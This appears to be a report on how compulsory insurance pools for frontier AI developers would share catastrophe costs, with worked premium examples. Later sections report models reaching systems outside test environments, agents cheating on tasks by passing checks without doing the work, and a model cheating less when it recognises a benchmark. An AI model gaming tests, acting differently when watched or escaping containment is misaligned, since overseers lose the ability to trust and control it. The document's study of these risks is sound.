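A regulator can also order companies to provide information. The US Treasury does this for terrorism insurance (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Each year it publishes a detailed scenario and has insurers estimate what they would have to pay. Answering has been compulsory since 2017, except for insurers with less than $10 million of the relevant premiums, and at least 90% of them respond. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.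 The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes, which would help a compulsory pool estimate how much money it might need. They acknowledge that an AI disaster could be much larger and less predictable than anything in the terrorism scenarios, but point out that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001.

The exercise measures how much damage an event would do, not how likely each developer is to cause it, so it would not show which developer is risky. The Treasury also receives only anonymous, combined results. To set individual premiums, a regulator would have to ask the developers themselves about matters it could check, such as test results and incidents.

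### What the new auditors will and will not tell an insurer

On September 29, 2026, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI). They promised to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and to have an internal team, an independent auditor and a board committee check that the controls work. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reported on December 6 that the companies had agreed to hire the auditors by December 31. They have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

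The auditors may find much of what an underwriter needs, but they report to the company's own board, and the accord gives insurers no right to see their findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method, so one company's results may not be comparable with another's. The auditors will judge whether controls work as intended, which does not amount to estimating the chance of a $10 billion loss. The accord is also voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

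Infosecurity Magazine also reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside the test environment. An insurer could base premiums on near misses like these. But charging more after every disclosure would give developers a reason to disclose less, unless hiding an incident cost them more than reporting it. Hiding a leak probably did cost Michigan's fuel stations more than reporting it.

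### How large the penalty for lying has to be

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) calculates the smallest penalty that makes lying to the insurer unprofitable. Its contract insures businesses that use AI agents and charges a toll for each action that could do damage. In the paper's example, a business declares a reliable model but uses an unreliable one, which saves it $200 in tolls on $1,000 of customer refunds. The insurer has a 30% chance of detecting the lie. The penalty must be at least the gain divided by the chance of detection, which is $200/0.3, or about $667. No penalty is large enough to deter a profitable lie that can never be detected.

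The contract also has to block other ways to pay less. An agent could split the $1,000 into ten refunds of $100, each in a separate session and just small enough to escape the toll. Chen adds up everything under the same owner's control, so the toll is $500 however the business divides the refunds. Another loophole is instructions that the system cannot read, which one model, Kimi K2.5, produced about 36% of the time in tests. If the contract treated them as harmless, a business could pay less by using a model that often fails, so Chen charges a fee each time.

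Two conditions make the scheme viable without compulsion or outside money. Before paying any premium, each business must prefer the contract to staying out, by an amount *S* that is not negative. Its expected tolls must also exceed the insurer's expected costs by an amount *D* that is not negative. The insurer can then charge a premium of

*αS* − *βD*,

where *α* is between 0 and 1 and *β* is not negative. Every business is willing to join, and the insurer at least breaks even on average as long as *α* times the average *S* plus (1 − *β*) times the average *D* is not negative. If *α* is 0 and *β* is 1, the insurer refunds the whole surplus in advance. Each type then pays exactly its own expected cost, and nobody subsidises anybody else. Chen assumes both conditions instead of proving them, and a lower premium for reliable models adds to the gain from lying, so the penalty has to rise with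 it.

For the earlier industry, the same formula gives a penalty of $667 million, because a risky firm that passes as safe saves $200 million a year. The penalty has to be larger when the chance of detection is lower. At a 5% chance, it is $4 billion, which is everything the firm in the judgment-proof example owns.

Chen also assumes that honest firms are never penalised. Suppose instead that auditors flag 30% of the risky firms that claim to be safe, but also 10% of the firms that really are safe. A penalty of $667 million would then cost a safe firm an average of $67 million a year. The regulator could lower the premium for safe firms to compensate, but risky firms would then save more by lying, so the penalty would have to rise too. With a penalty of $1 billion and no premium, lying saves a risky firm nothing on average, and a safe firm pays its fair $100 million a year entirely through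 mistaken penalties. This is one of Cremer and McLean's bets, with an audit result in place of another firm's report. If the auditors flagged only 15% of the risky firms, the penalty would have to be $4 billion, and the regulator would have to pay $300 million a year to every firm that reported being safe.

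## Which schemes have been proposed for frontier AI developers, and who would subsidise whom?

Nobody seems to have published a formal model of a compulsory pool in which transfers between AI developers sum to zero. The existing proposals are policy designs, written mainly by legal scholars and people who work in insurance. They specify who must take part and what the scheme pays for, but most give few details of how members would share the cost. Who would subsidise whom becomes clear only when their rules are applied to a numerical example.

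The closest formal work does not cover frontier AI developers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* models a company that insures the users of its AI agents, and expects high-risk users to buy the highest coverage limits. *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance* (2026) studies poor communities whose members each pay a fraction of every loss as it happens. It proves that pooling can lower every member's chance of eventual ruin, provided, among other things, that the fractions cover the whole loss and each member pays on average exactly what its own losses cost. Members gain because their payments become steadier, though their average cost stays the same. A pool must know how risky each member is to set such fractions, so the theorem does not address hidden risk.

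### Who would have to join, and who would pay

In a 2025 article, Trout proposes requiring only the few developers at the frontier to buy insurance, and only against specific catastrophes. Each would need a policy of at least about $2 billion from an insurer with a strong credit rating. The policy could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or systemic failures caused by AI agents. Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate for many developers and their business customers to hold about $100 million of cover against all sorts of harm. Insurers would sell that cover, but would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and would probably compete on price while waiting for claims data.

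Other proposals make developers or the government responsible for more of the loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mutual owned by frontier developers, with a government backstop above it. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) would combine compulsory private insurance with an industry pool and federal reinsurance. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) would make developers pay the damages that a competitor could not. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) would give insurers the work that several recent bills assign to paid auditors.

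| Proposal | Who pays first | Who pays for larger losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trout | A mutual, or an association of insurers | The developer, above the policy limit |
| Trout and colleagues | A mutual and private insurers | Catastrophe bond investors and the government |
| Stetler | Private insurers and an industry pool | The government, as reinsurer |
| Friedman | The developer, usually until it runs out of money | All the other frontier developers |
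| Weil | Competing insurers | Other developers, the government or both |

### What a $2 billion policy would cost

After talking to insurers, Trout expects a few of them might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. Probably nobody would sell cover much above $500 million. If the same rate applied to a $2 billion policy, the premium would be $120 million to $200 million a year.

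That is far above the fair premium, which is $20 million for a safe developer with a 1% chance of using up the whole policy and $60 million for a risky one with a 3% chance. Most of what either developer paid would go to insurers for bearing a risk they cannot measure well.

A mutual could keep that money in the industry. Suppose half of its members are safe, each member pays $120 million a year, and the mutual returns whatever it does not need in equal dividends. On average, each member gets back $80 million a year and so pays a net $40 million. Safe developers then pay $20 million more than their fair premium, and risky ones pay $20 million less. In return for the lower price, the members have to cover the losses themselves in a bad year.

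Trout would have policymakers encourage AI developers to form a mutual, and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, regulators make insurers cover a risk together. Trout expects it to charge much more than a mutual and to invest less in preventing losses. If regulators responded by holding its premiums below its costs, the insurers' shareholders or other customers would subsidise the developers.

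Either institution would have trouble telling a careful developer from a careless one. Trout accepts that premiums may depend mostly on easily checked facts, such as the scale of a company's operations and the sectors that use its products. Developers of similar size would then pay similar premiums, and the careful ones would subsidise the rest. A mutual might do better than outside insurers because its members could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done in their industry. Those engineers would know what to look for, but developers might not want a competitor's staff to inspect them.

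Trout and colleagues call their proposed mutual a "group captive", which is easy to confuse with the captives that Trout's mandate would ban. A pure captive insures only its parent company, so the parent still bears its own losses, whereas the members of a group captive insure one another.

### Which losses should the industry share?

Stetler's industry pool would cover recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, while the mutual proposed by Trout and colleagues would cover catastrophes. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) is closer to Stetler's plan. It predicts that mutual pools will appear next in sectors whose members face similar AI risks, and that these pools will cover routine losses themselves and buy reinsurance for large ones.

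Frequent claims make it easier to limit the cross-subsidy. If a safe developer averages two claims a year and a risky one averages six, and claims arrive independently, the safe developer has about a 5% chance of making five or more claims in a year, compared with about 71% for the risky one. After a year or two, the pool could charge most members roughly what they cost. Frequent claims also let a pool build reserves steadily. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates a pool for firms that use AI, which collects $7.8 million in premiums over 300 days and pays $4.7 million in claims.

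In Stetler's plan, hidden risk would therefore matter most in the federal layer. Suppose the government pays the last $8 billion of a $10 billion loss. If it charges developers nothing, taxpayers spend an average of $80 million a year on each safe developer and $240 million on each risky one. If it charges every developer $160 million a year and there are equal numbers of each type, taxpayers break even on average, but each safe developer pays $80 million more than its average cost to the government.

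A developer's record of small claims might help the government set a better price. Weil argues that tighter security, stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both ordinary losses and catastrophes. Weil cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and says the weakened safeguards and failed containment that did limited damage there could also lead to a disaster. If Weil is right, developers with many small claims are also more likely to cause a large one, and the government could charge them more.

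### Paying for a competitor's catastrophe

Under Friedman's proposal, a developer that causes a catastrophe normally pays until it has nothing left, and the other frontier developers pay the rest of the damages. Friedman takes the idea from the state associations that pay claims when an American insurer fails.

Suppose there are four developers, two safe and two risky, with $4 billion each. One of them causes $10 billion of damage. It pays its $4 billion, and the other three have to pay the remaining $6 billion.

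With equal shares, each would owe $2 billion. A safe developer has one safe competitor and two risky ones, which together have a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, so it pays an average of $140 million a year. A risky developer pays an average of $100 million a year, because it has two safe competitors and one risky one, and never contributes to its own shortfall.

Friedman would make riskier developers pay larger shares. In the last column below, a risky developer's share is three times that of a safe one, which matches the ratio of their true probabilities.

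| Yearly average, $ million | Damage the developer could not pay itself | Pays for competitors, equal shares | Pays for competitors, shares by risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe developer | 60 | 140 | 81 |
| Risky developer | 180 | 100 | 159 |

Safe developers would still pay $21 million a year more than their own shortfall, even if the regulator knew everyone's risk exactly.

This money goes to victims who would otherwise get nothing more, not to the risky developer, which has already lost everything by the time its competitors start to pay. The developer still stands to lose $4 billion, so the scheme gives it no new reason to be careless. Friedman describes the developer's solvency as a kind of deductible.

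Friedman is not sure that a developer should always have to fail before its competitors pay. The developer might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous company might buy what was left of it. If competitors paid earlier, they would be subsidising the developer that caused the harm. Friedman suggests treating such payments as loans. A developer that repaid its loan in full, with interest, would have received no subsidy, but a company that owes $6 billion more than it owns may never repay it.

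The more realistic difficulty is measuring risk. Friedman would use a formula based on computing power, the number of parameters in a developer's models, and revenue from AI. This is inspired by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits and charges banks by formula. Friedman argues that developers would then try to become safer to owe less. But all three inputs measure size, so a developer that improved its containment without shrinking would owe the same amount.

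The scheme would have to improve safety mainly by giving developers a reason to make their competitors safer. In the example with equal shares, if the other developers could get one risky developer to cut its risk to 1%, each of them would save $40 million a year. Friedman expects developers to agree on safety practices, share tools for controlling AI systems and pay for outside audits, and would exempt them from antitrust law if necessary.

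Friedman also expects developers to form mutuals to cover these debts, perhaps with basic cover for any member that meets a minimum standard and more cover for members with better safety practices. But Andraos and Ghossoub found that when risk is hidden, riskier firms must get at least as much cover as safer ones. Friedman's version can therefore work only if the mutual checks members' practices itself instead of inferring their risk from the policies they choose.

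### Insurers instead of auditors

Several recent bills would have developers hire private organisations to audit their safety. Weil objects that an auditor wants repeat business from the developer it is judging. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks could take their securities to whichever agency would rate them highest. An insurer loses money if it is too lenient, so Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let insurers hire the experts who would otherwise work as auditors.

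The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. Insurers would look at a developer's training compute, its safety evaluations and how widely it deploys its models. Each policy would cover the whole developer for a year. A large new training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights so that anyone can run it, would trigger a new assessment.

If insurers could measure risk perfectly, competition would make each developer pay for its own risk, with no cross-subsidy. In practice, developers that look alike to insurers would pay the same. Weil expects insurers to charge more when a developer is hard to assess, and welcomes this because it gives developers a reason to be more open. But a careful developer with secrets to protect might then pay more than its risk justifies.

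Weil's argument is strongest for losses that happen fairly often. An insurer that charged a risky developer the price for a safe one would have about a 74% chance of paying no catastrophe claim for ten years, and its managers might have left before it paid one. Very large catastrophes add another problem, because an insurer cannot lose more than it owns. Weil accepts this, and would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

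Weil and Trout disagree about how many insurers there should be. Trout wants a single insurer, because competitors could copy an insurer's safety advice or take its customers once it had made them safer. Weil relies on competition to keep prices accurate. A single insurer can make safe developers subsidise risky ones for as long as the law requires them to buy from it. Under Weil's plan, a competitor that could identify the safe developers would offer them a lower price.

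### Does a mandate "eliminate adverse selection"?

Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), gives three reasons for requiring developers to buy insurance. Developers cannot pay for the worst harm they might do. The most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. And a mandate "eliminates adverse selection" and spreads the risk further, which keeps premiums down.

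A mandate stops safe developers from going without insurance, which lowers the average premium. The scheme's other rules determine whether safe developers stay in the same pool as risky ones.

One way for safe developers to avoid subsidising risky ones is to choose a different insurer. In the earlier example with two insurers, the one with more safe customers could charge $80 million less for the same cover, even though every firm was insured. Weil's plan allows this kind of sorting. The sorting does no harm if the aim is accurate pricing and the price difference reflects real differences in risk, but it defeats a plan to make safe developers support risky ones.

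Developers can also buy only the minimum cover the law requires. With equal numbers of safe and risky firms, a single insurer would charge each firm $40 million for $2 billion of cover, which is $20 million more than a safe firm's fair premium. If a loss could reach $10 billion, the other $8 billion would remain outside the pool, and risky firms would be the most eager to insure it.

With competing insurers, a $2 billion minimum might not create a pool. In the model with separate contracts, safe firms chose $3.33 billion of cover without a mandate, so a $2 billion minimum would change nothing. The law would affect developers that are indifferent to risk or could not pay their damages, since they might otherwise buy no insurance. But insurers could still offer safe developers slightly more than the minimum at a price that suited them better. In the earlier example, competing insurers formed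 a single pool only when the minimum was above about $4.5 billion.

The third way to leave the pool is to use a captive. A safe developer that covered the required $2 billion this way would save the $40 million premium but take on $20 million a year in expected losses. It would also bear more risk, a burden equivalent to about $18 million on the earlier figures, so it would be about $2 million better off. Once the safe developers had left, the premium for the risky ones would rise to $60 million.

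Size matters as well as safety, because a captive needs a wealthy parent. Trout expects companies such as Google DeepMind and Microsoft to insure themselves if the law lets them, which would leave smaller developers with nobody to share the risk. The ban on pure captives is meant to prevent this. It would also need to cover reinsurance, because otherwise a developer could have a highly rated insurer issue the policy and pass the whole risk back to the developer's captive, which the industry calls fronting.

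The 2024 claim is therefore much closer to true of the mandate Trout designed in 2025 than of mandates in general. With one insurer and no captives, safe developers have no cheaper way to meet the requirement, though they could still avoid it by staying below the threshold that defines a frontier developer. The insurer still would not know which members were risky, so safe members would pay higher premiums than their own risk warrants.

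### Equal shares, shares by size and shares by risk

Most of these schemes could share costs in any of three ways. This example compares them using four hypothetical developers, two large and two small. The large ones use three times as much computing power as the small ones, and risk rises in proportion. One developer of each size is careful, and the other is three times as risky. The yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss is 1.5% for the careful large developer and 4.5% for the riskier one, and 0.5% for the careful small developer and 1.5% for the riskier one.

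In the last column, each developer pays the average expected loss for developers of its size and inspection class. The inspection classifies developers correctly four times in five.

| Average yearly payment, $ million | Fair premium | Equal shares | Shares by computing power | Size and inspection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large, careful | 150 | 200 | 300 | 246 |
| Large, careless | 450 | 200 | 300 | 354 |
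| Small, careful | 50 | 200 | 100 | 82 |
| Small, careless | 150 | 200 | 100 | 118 |
| Total cross-subsidy | 0 | 250 | 200 | 128 |

If the payments are split equally, as they are in the American nuclear industry after an accident, only the large careless developer gains, and even the small careless developer subsidises it.

Sharing by computing power protects the small developers, but it reduces the total cross-subsidy by only a fifth. The large careful developer is worse off than before because it now pays twice its fair premium.

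Sharing costs by computing power has no advantage if computing power is unrelated to risk. Suppose both careful developers have a 1% risk and both careless ones have a 3% risk. Equal shares would charge each careful developer $100 million too much. Shares by computing power would charge the large careful developer $200 million too much and the small careless developer $200 million too little, so the total overcharge would be $200 million either way.

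Revenue has similar drawbacks and also misses some kinds of risk. A developer that publishes its model's weights for free may earn little from a model that thousands of people can misuse. A developer that uses its most capable model only internally may earn nothing from it directly. Friedman's formula combines revenue with two other measures, which would make these gaps less serious.

The sharing rule also affects how much a developer gains from becoming safer. If the small careless developer became careful, it would reduce expected losses by $100 million a year. When members split losses after they happen, it would keep $25 million of that saving with equal shares and $12.5 million with shares by computing power. With the inspection, its expected premium would fall by $36 million. The large careless developer would keep a little over a third of its saving with either computing-power shares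 or the inspection.

If every member's risk were known, a pool could remove the cross-subsidy even if it collected money only after a loss. It would charge each member a share of every loss equal to that member's share of the total risk, which satisfies the fairness condition in *Linear Risk Sharing in Community-Based Insurance*. The large careless developer, with 4.5 of the industry's 8 percentage points of risk, would pay 56% of every loss. After a $10 billion catastrophe, it would owe $5.6 billion, even if a competitor had caused it.

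If developers wrote the rules of their own mutual, they would probably disagree about which of these rules to adopt. Of the three workable rules in the table, equal shares are the cheapest for both large developers and the most expensive for both small ones. The careful large developer has a good reason to want accurate inspections, but it would pay less than under equal shares only if the inspectors were right more than about 90% of the time.

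### What the law requires so far

No country seems to require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. The US Congress had not passed an AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers. Weil writes that Congress would have to amend the bill to connect those assessments to insurance. If it did, the bill's size thresholds could determine who joined a pool. A "very large" developer is one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over the past three years. For a "large" developer, the figures are $50 million and $1 billion. The lower threshold would bring in more members to share a loss, but some of them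 might struggle to pay for a $2 billion policy. Trout suggests that if smaller developers had to join, the required cover could rise with a developer's activity.

Anthropic has circulated a draft AI safety bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists the bill's main duties, which include testing, public safety plans, incident reports and outside evaluation, but not insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop like the one for nuclear accidents and introduce it in stages.

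States have mostly chosen disclosure or auditing. California's 2025 law requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards, but it does not focus on who is liable for harm (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Weil reports that Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five private auditors, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

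Liability law matters because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. Weil and Arnold warn in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that insurance probably will not work without liability law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would free developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Their liability insurance would then pay nothing after a catastrophe caused by ordinary carelessness.

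Others want to increase developers' liability. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that a House Democrat published a draft bill in October 2026 that would make it easier to sue them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would make developers liable for catastrophes even if they had taken every reasonable precaution. If several developers had helped to build the AI model that did the harm, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. That developer could then recover money from the others in proportion to their contributions to the harm. A solvent developer might therefore end up paying for a bankrupt one, as in Friedman's scheme, but only if both had worked on the same model.

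The model bill does not require insurance, and one clause might prevent it. To stop developers from passing their liability on to customers, the clause cancels any contract that makes someone other than a frontier developer cover a frontier developer's liability under the act. Read literally, the clause applies to insurance policies, even those from a mutual that the developers own. A state that wanted both strict liability and a compulsory pool would have to add an exception for insurers.

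## Do frontier AI developers meet the conditions for pooling?

Even a carefully drafted mandate would achieve little if AI developers differ too much from the firms in the theory. Pooling works best when there are many firms and their losses are unrelated. Adverse selection is a reason to make insurance compulsory only if firms know more about their own risk than insurers do.

### Would the losses come one at a time?

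A pool of frontier developers would be very small. Six American companies signed the White House accord, while the nuclear scheme spreads each loss over 95 reactors. A small pool can still remove most of its members' risk, but only if their losses are independent.

Suppose *n* safe firms split every loss equally, so that each pays the average of all their losses. Let *ρ* be the correlation between any two firms' losses, which is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if the firms always suffer them together. The variance of what each firm pays is then the variance of its own losses multiplied by

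1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*.

In the earlier examples, a safe firm that faced a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion loss alone had a burden of risk of $50 million a year. The burden is proportional to the variance, so it falls as follows.

| Correlation between firms' losses | Burden per firm in a pool of 5, $ million | Burden per firm in a pool of 95, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 5.5 |
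| 0.5 | 30 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 46 | 45 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even 95 members could remove only half of the burden.

The correlation between the firms' losses is about 0.5 if half of each firm's 1% risk comes from an event that would hit all of them at once. If that event happened, five firms would owe $50 billion in total, and each would pay $10 billion with or without a pool. If each had only $4 billion, the victims would get $20 billion, also with or without a pool.

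Correlation also makes the pool a worse deal for safe firms. With equal numbers of safe and risky firms, a safe firm still pays $100 million a year more than its expected losses but gets less protection.

Nobody seems to have estimated this correlation for AI developers. They train their models in similar ways, so their models may share faults, and an attack that works on one may work on others. They also share suppliers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceXAI, which develops the competing Grok models. A serious breach of the data centres providing that computing power might therefore harm both companies.

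Insurers usually worry about a different kind of correlation, between businesses that use the same model. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of AI deployments depend on three providers, so one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in the same week. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 kinds of threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and treats this correlation as the only genuinely new obstacle to insuring AI. It is a severe problem for an insurer of businesses that use AI, but in a pool of developers the same event would be one member's large loss. The other members could help pay for it if their own models had not failed too.

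Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A mutual that collects money only after a loss might therefore have to charge its members just as their revenue and share prices were falling. Collecting more of the money in advance would reduce this problem.

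### Do developers know their own risk?

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, suggests that developers only partly know how risky they are. Anthropic warns that dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed until after a model's release, and that a model that recognises a safety test may behave differently during it, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. These admissions are weaker evidence than they look, because companies about to sell shares commonly list every risk they can think of, as an expert points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

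If developers knew no more than insurers, there would be no adverse selection. Suppose half the firms are safe and half are risky, but none knows which it is. Each would estimate its own risk at 2% and pay up to $300 million for cover that costs an insurer $200 million on average, so every firm would buy it without a mandate.

Developers probably know something about their own risk, since they see their test results, near misses and unreleased models. Suppose each firm's private tests classify it correctly with probability *a*. A firm that gets a good result then has an average risk of (3 − 2*a*)%, and will pay up to 150 × (3 − 2*a*) million dollars for cover. If the tests are right 80% of the time, it will pay up to $210 million, so it still accepts the $200 million premium. It leaves the pool only if the tests are right more than five-sixths (about 83%) of the time.

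A voluntary pool can survive a fair amount of private knowledge if firms dislike risk. Firms that are indifferent to risk leave as soon as their tests are any better than guessing. As developers get better at measuring danger, they will have more reason to leave, unless insurers see the same results.

### What if the most cautious developers buy the most cover?

In *advantageous selection*, the opposite of adverse selection, safer buyers take out more cover. This could happen among AI developers if the careful ones also worry more.

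Suppose a careful developer has a 1% annual risk of causing a catastrophe and is anxious enough to pay up to $250 million for cover. A careless one has a 3% risk but believes it is 0.5%, and will pay at most $50 million. At a premium of $200 million, only careful developers buy. Insurers pay out an average of $100 million a year for each of them, and competition pushes the premium down to that level. The market doesn't unravel, and careful developers get full cover at a fair price, but the firms most likely to cause a catastrophe are uninsured.

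A mandate would bring in the careless developers and raise the premium to $200 million. This is the reverse of the usual theory, in which risky firms stay in the market and a mandate brings back the safe ones. Each careful developer would pay $100 million a year more for the same cover. The case for compulsion would be that it ensures victims get paid, as with compulsory car insurance.

Selection among frontier AI developers may be advantageous, given Trout's earlier argument that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risk. Trout also expects overconfidence to be common in an industry with so many young companies backed by venture capital. But insurers have sold too few policies to developers for anyone to test this, and adverse and advantageous selection could occur at once.

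### How long would it take claims to reveal a risky firm?

An insurer that cannot tell safe firms from risky ones at the start would need centuries to learn the difference from their claims, because catastrophes are so rare.

Suppose the insurer starts with even odds that a firm is safe or risky. A year with a catastrophe is three times as likely for a risky firm, so it multiplies the odds that the firm is risky by 3. A year without one is slightly more likely for a safe firm, at 99% against 97%, so it multiplies those odds by 97/99. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the firm is in fact risky, the logarithm of the odds rises each year by an average of

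0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(97/99) = 0.0330 − 0.0198 = 0.0132.

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or about 3.00. The average firm's record adds 0.0132 a year, so it takes about 230 years to reach that level.

Showing that a safe firm is safe takes even longer. The same calculation gives an average gain of 0.0092 a year, so it would take about 325 years. Even a firm with a perfect record would need 147 years. Ten years without a catastrophe would raise the chance that a firm is safe only from 50% to 55%.

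A pool could learn its members' average risk faster by combining their records. Even so, with ten independent firms that all had the same risk, it would take about 23 years to tell whether that risk was 1% or 3%, and the firms' products would change within a year. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles every four months, or grows about eightfold a year. They conclude that risk models built on past claims will always lag behind the technology.

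### What do cheating rates tell an insurer?

Tests produce evidence much faster than catastrophes do. The security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by passing a check without doing the work. The rates below are averages over 25 scenarios, published by early December 2026. The rates for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, and the rest come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*.

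| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

By the same method as before, an insurer would need only about 26 runs on average to get 20-to-1 evidence that a model cheats 8% of the time rather than 0.8%.

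An insurer could not set premiums in proportion to these cheating rates, because they are not probabilities of catastrophe. If the fair annual premium for $10 billion of cover were $100 million at a rate of 0.8%, it would be $7.85 billion at a rate of 62.8%. A developer's chance of causing a disaster also depends on what its models can do, who uses them and what safeguards they have. A weak model that often cheats may be less dangerous than a powerful one that rarely does. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the harm could grow with capability even if the cheating rate stays constant.

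The rates are also for individual models, so an insurer covering a company would have to decide how much weight to give each of its models. The rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Another test could produce a different ranking. When Gray Swan measured resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent works with, attacks on two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, succeeded only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

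Still, the figures may contain some information about larger risks. Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, argues that models often learn to cheat in training and may then cheat in more serious work. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores in pricing as a substitute for claims data. A pool might reasonably use these scores to sort developers into broad classes, though nobody yet knows how often developers would be classified correctly.

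Charging by test score would also give developers a reason to improve the score without improving safety. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, but a model can still recognise that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that, in one environment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less often when the prompt described the environment as a benchmark.

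### Can the largest developers cover themselves?

Trout asks whether each developer could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most any company can insure against. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Trout thought at the time that such a liability would probably bankrupt most of the AI start-ups, though Anthropic and OpenAI might survive if investors were still willing to put in more money.

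Anthropic, at least, could now pay for a $10 billion catastrophe with less than 8% of the money it has on hand. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

A company this rich gains little from pooling a $10 billion loss. Suppose a safe firm is as risk-averse as a person with logarithmic utility of wealth. If it had $17 billion, it would pay up to $150 million a year for full cover, the same as the safe firm in the earlier examples. With $131 billion, it would pay at most $104 million, only $4 million more than its expected loss of $100 million, so it would leave the pool if more than about 2% of the members were risky.

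Pooling is worth much more to the same firm if a catastrophe could cost $100 billion. Its expected loss is then $1 billion a year, but it would pay up to $1.87 billion for cover. It would join a pool voluntarily if at most about 43% of the firms were risky. For rich developers, then, the case for pooling is strongest for losses far above the $2 billion policy that Trout proposes, which are also the losses a handful of firms would find hardest to pay.

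Not all of the $131 billion is available to pay damages. Anthropic has promised to spend about $518 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to a Reuters count reported by Eastern Eye, or roughly $800 billion according to thezvi. If a catastrophe cut its revenue, it would still owe most of that money. Smaller developers have far less money and would need the pool much more, but a developer rich enough to cover its own losses has little reason to share theirs.

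OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, which Google, Meta and Microsoft have used for some online risks since the 2010s, according to CSIS.

### What can a developer buy today?

Businesses' existing policies probably cover many small AI accidents, because insurers wrote most of them before generative AI was common and did not exclude it. These policies are much less useful for catastrophes. Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure.

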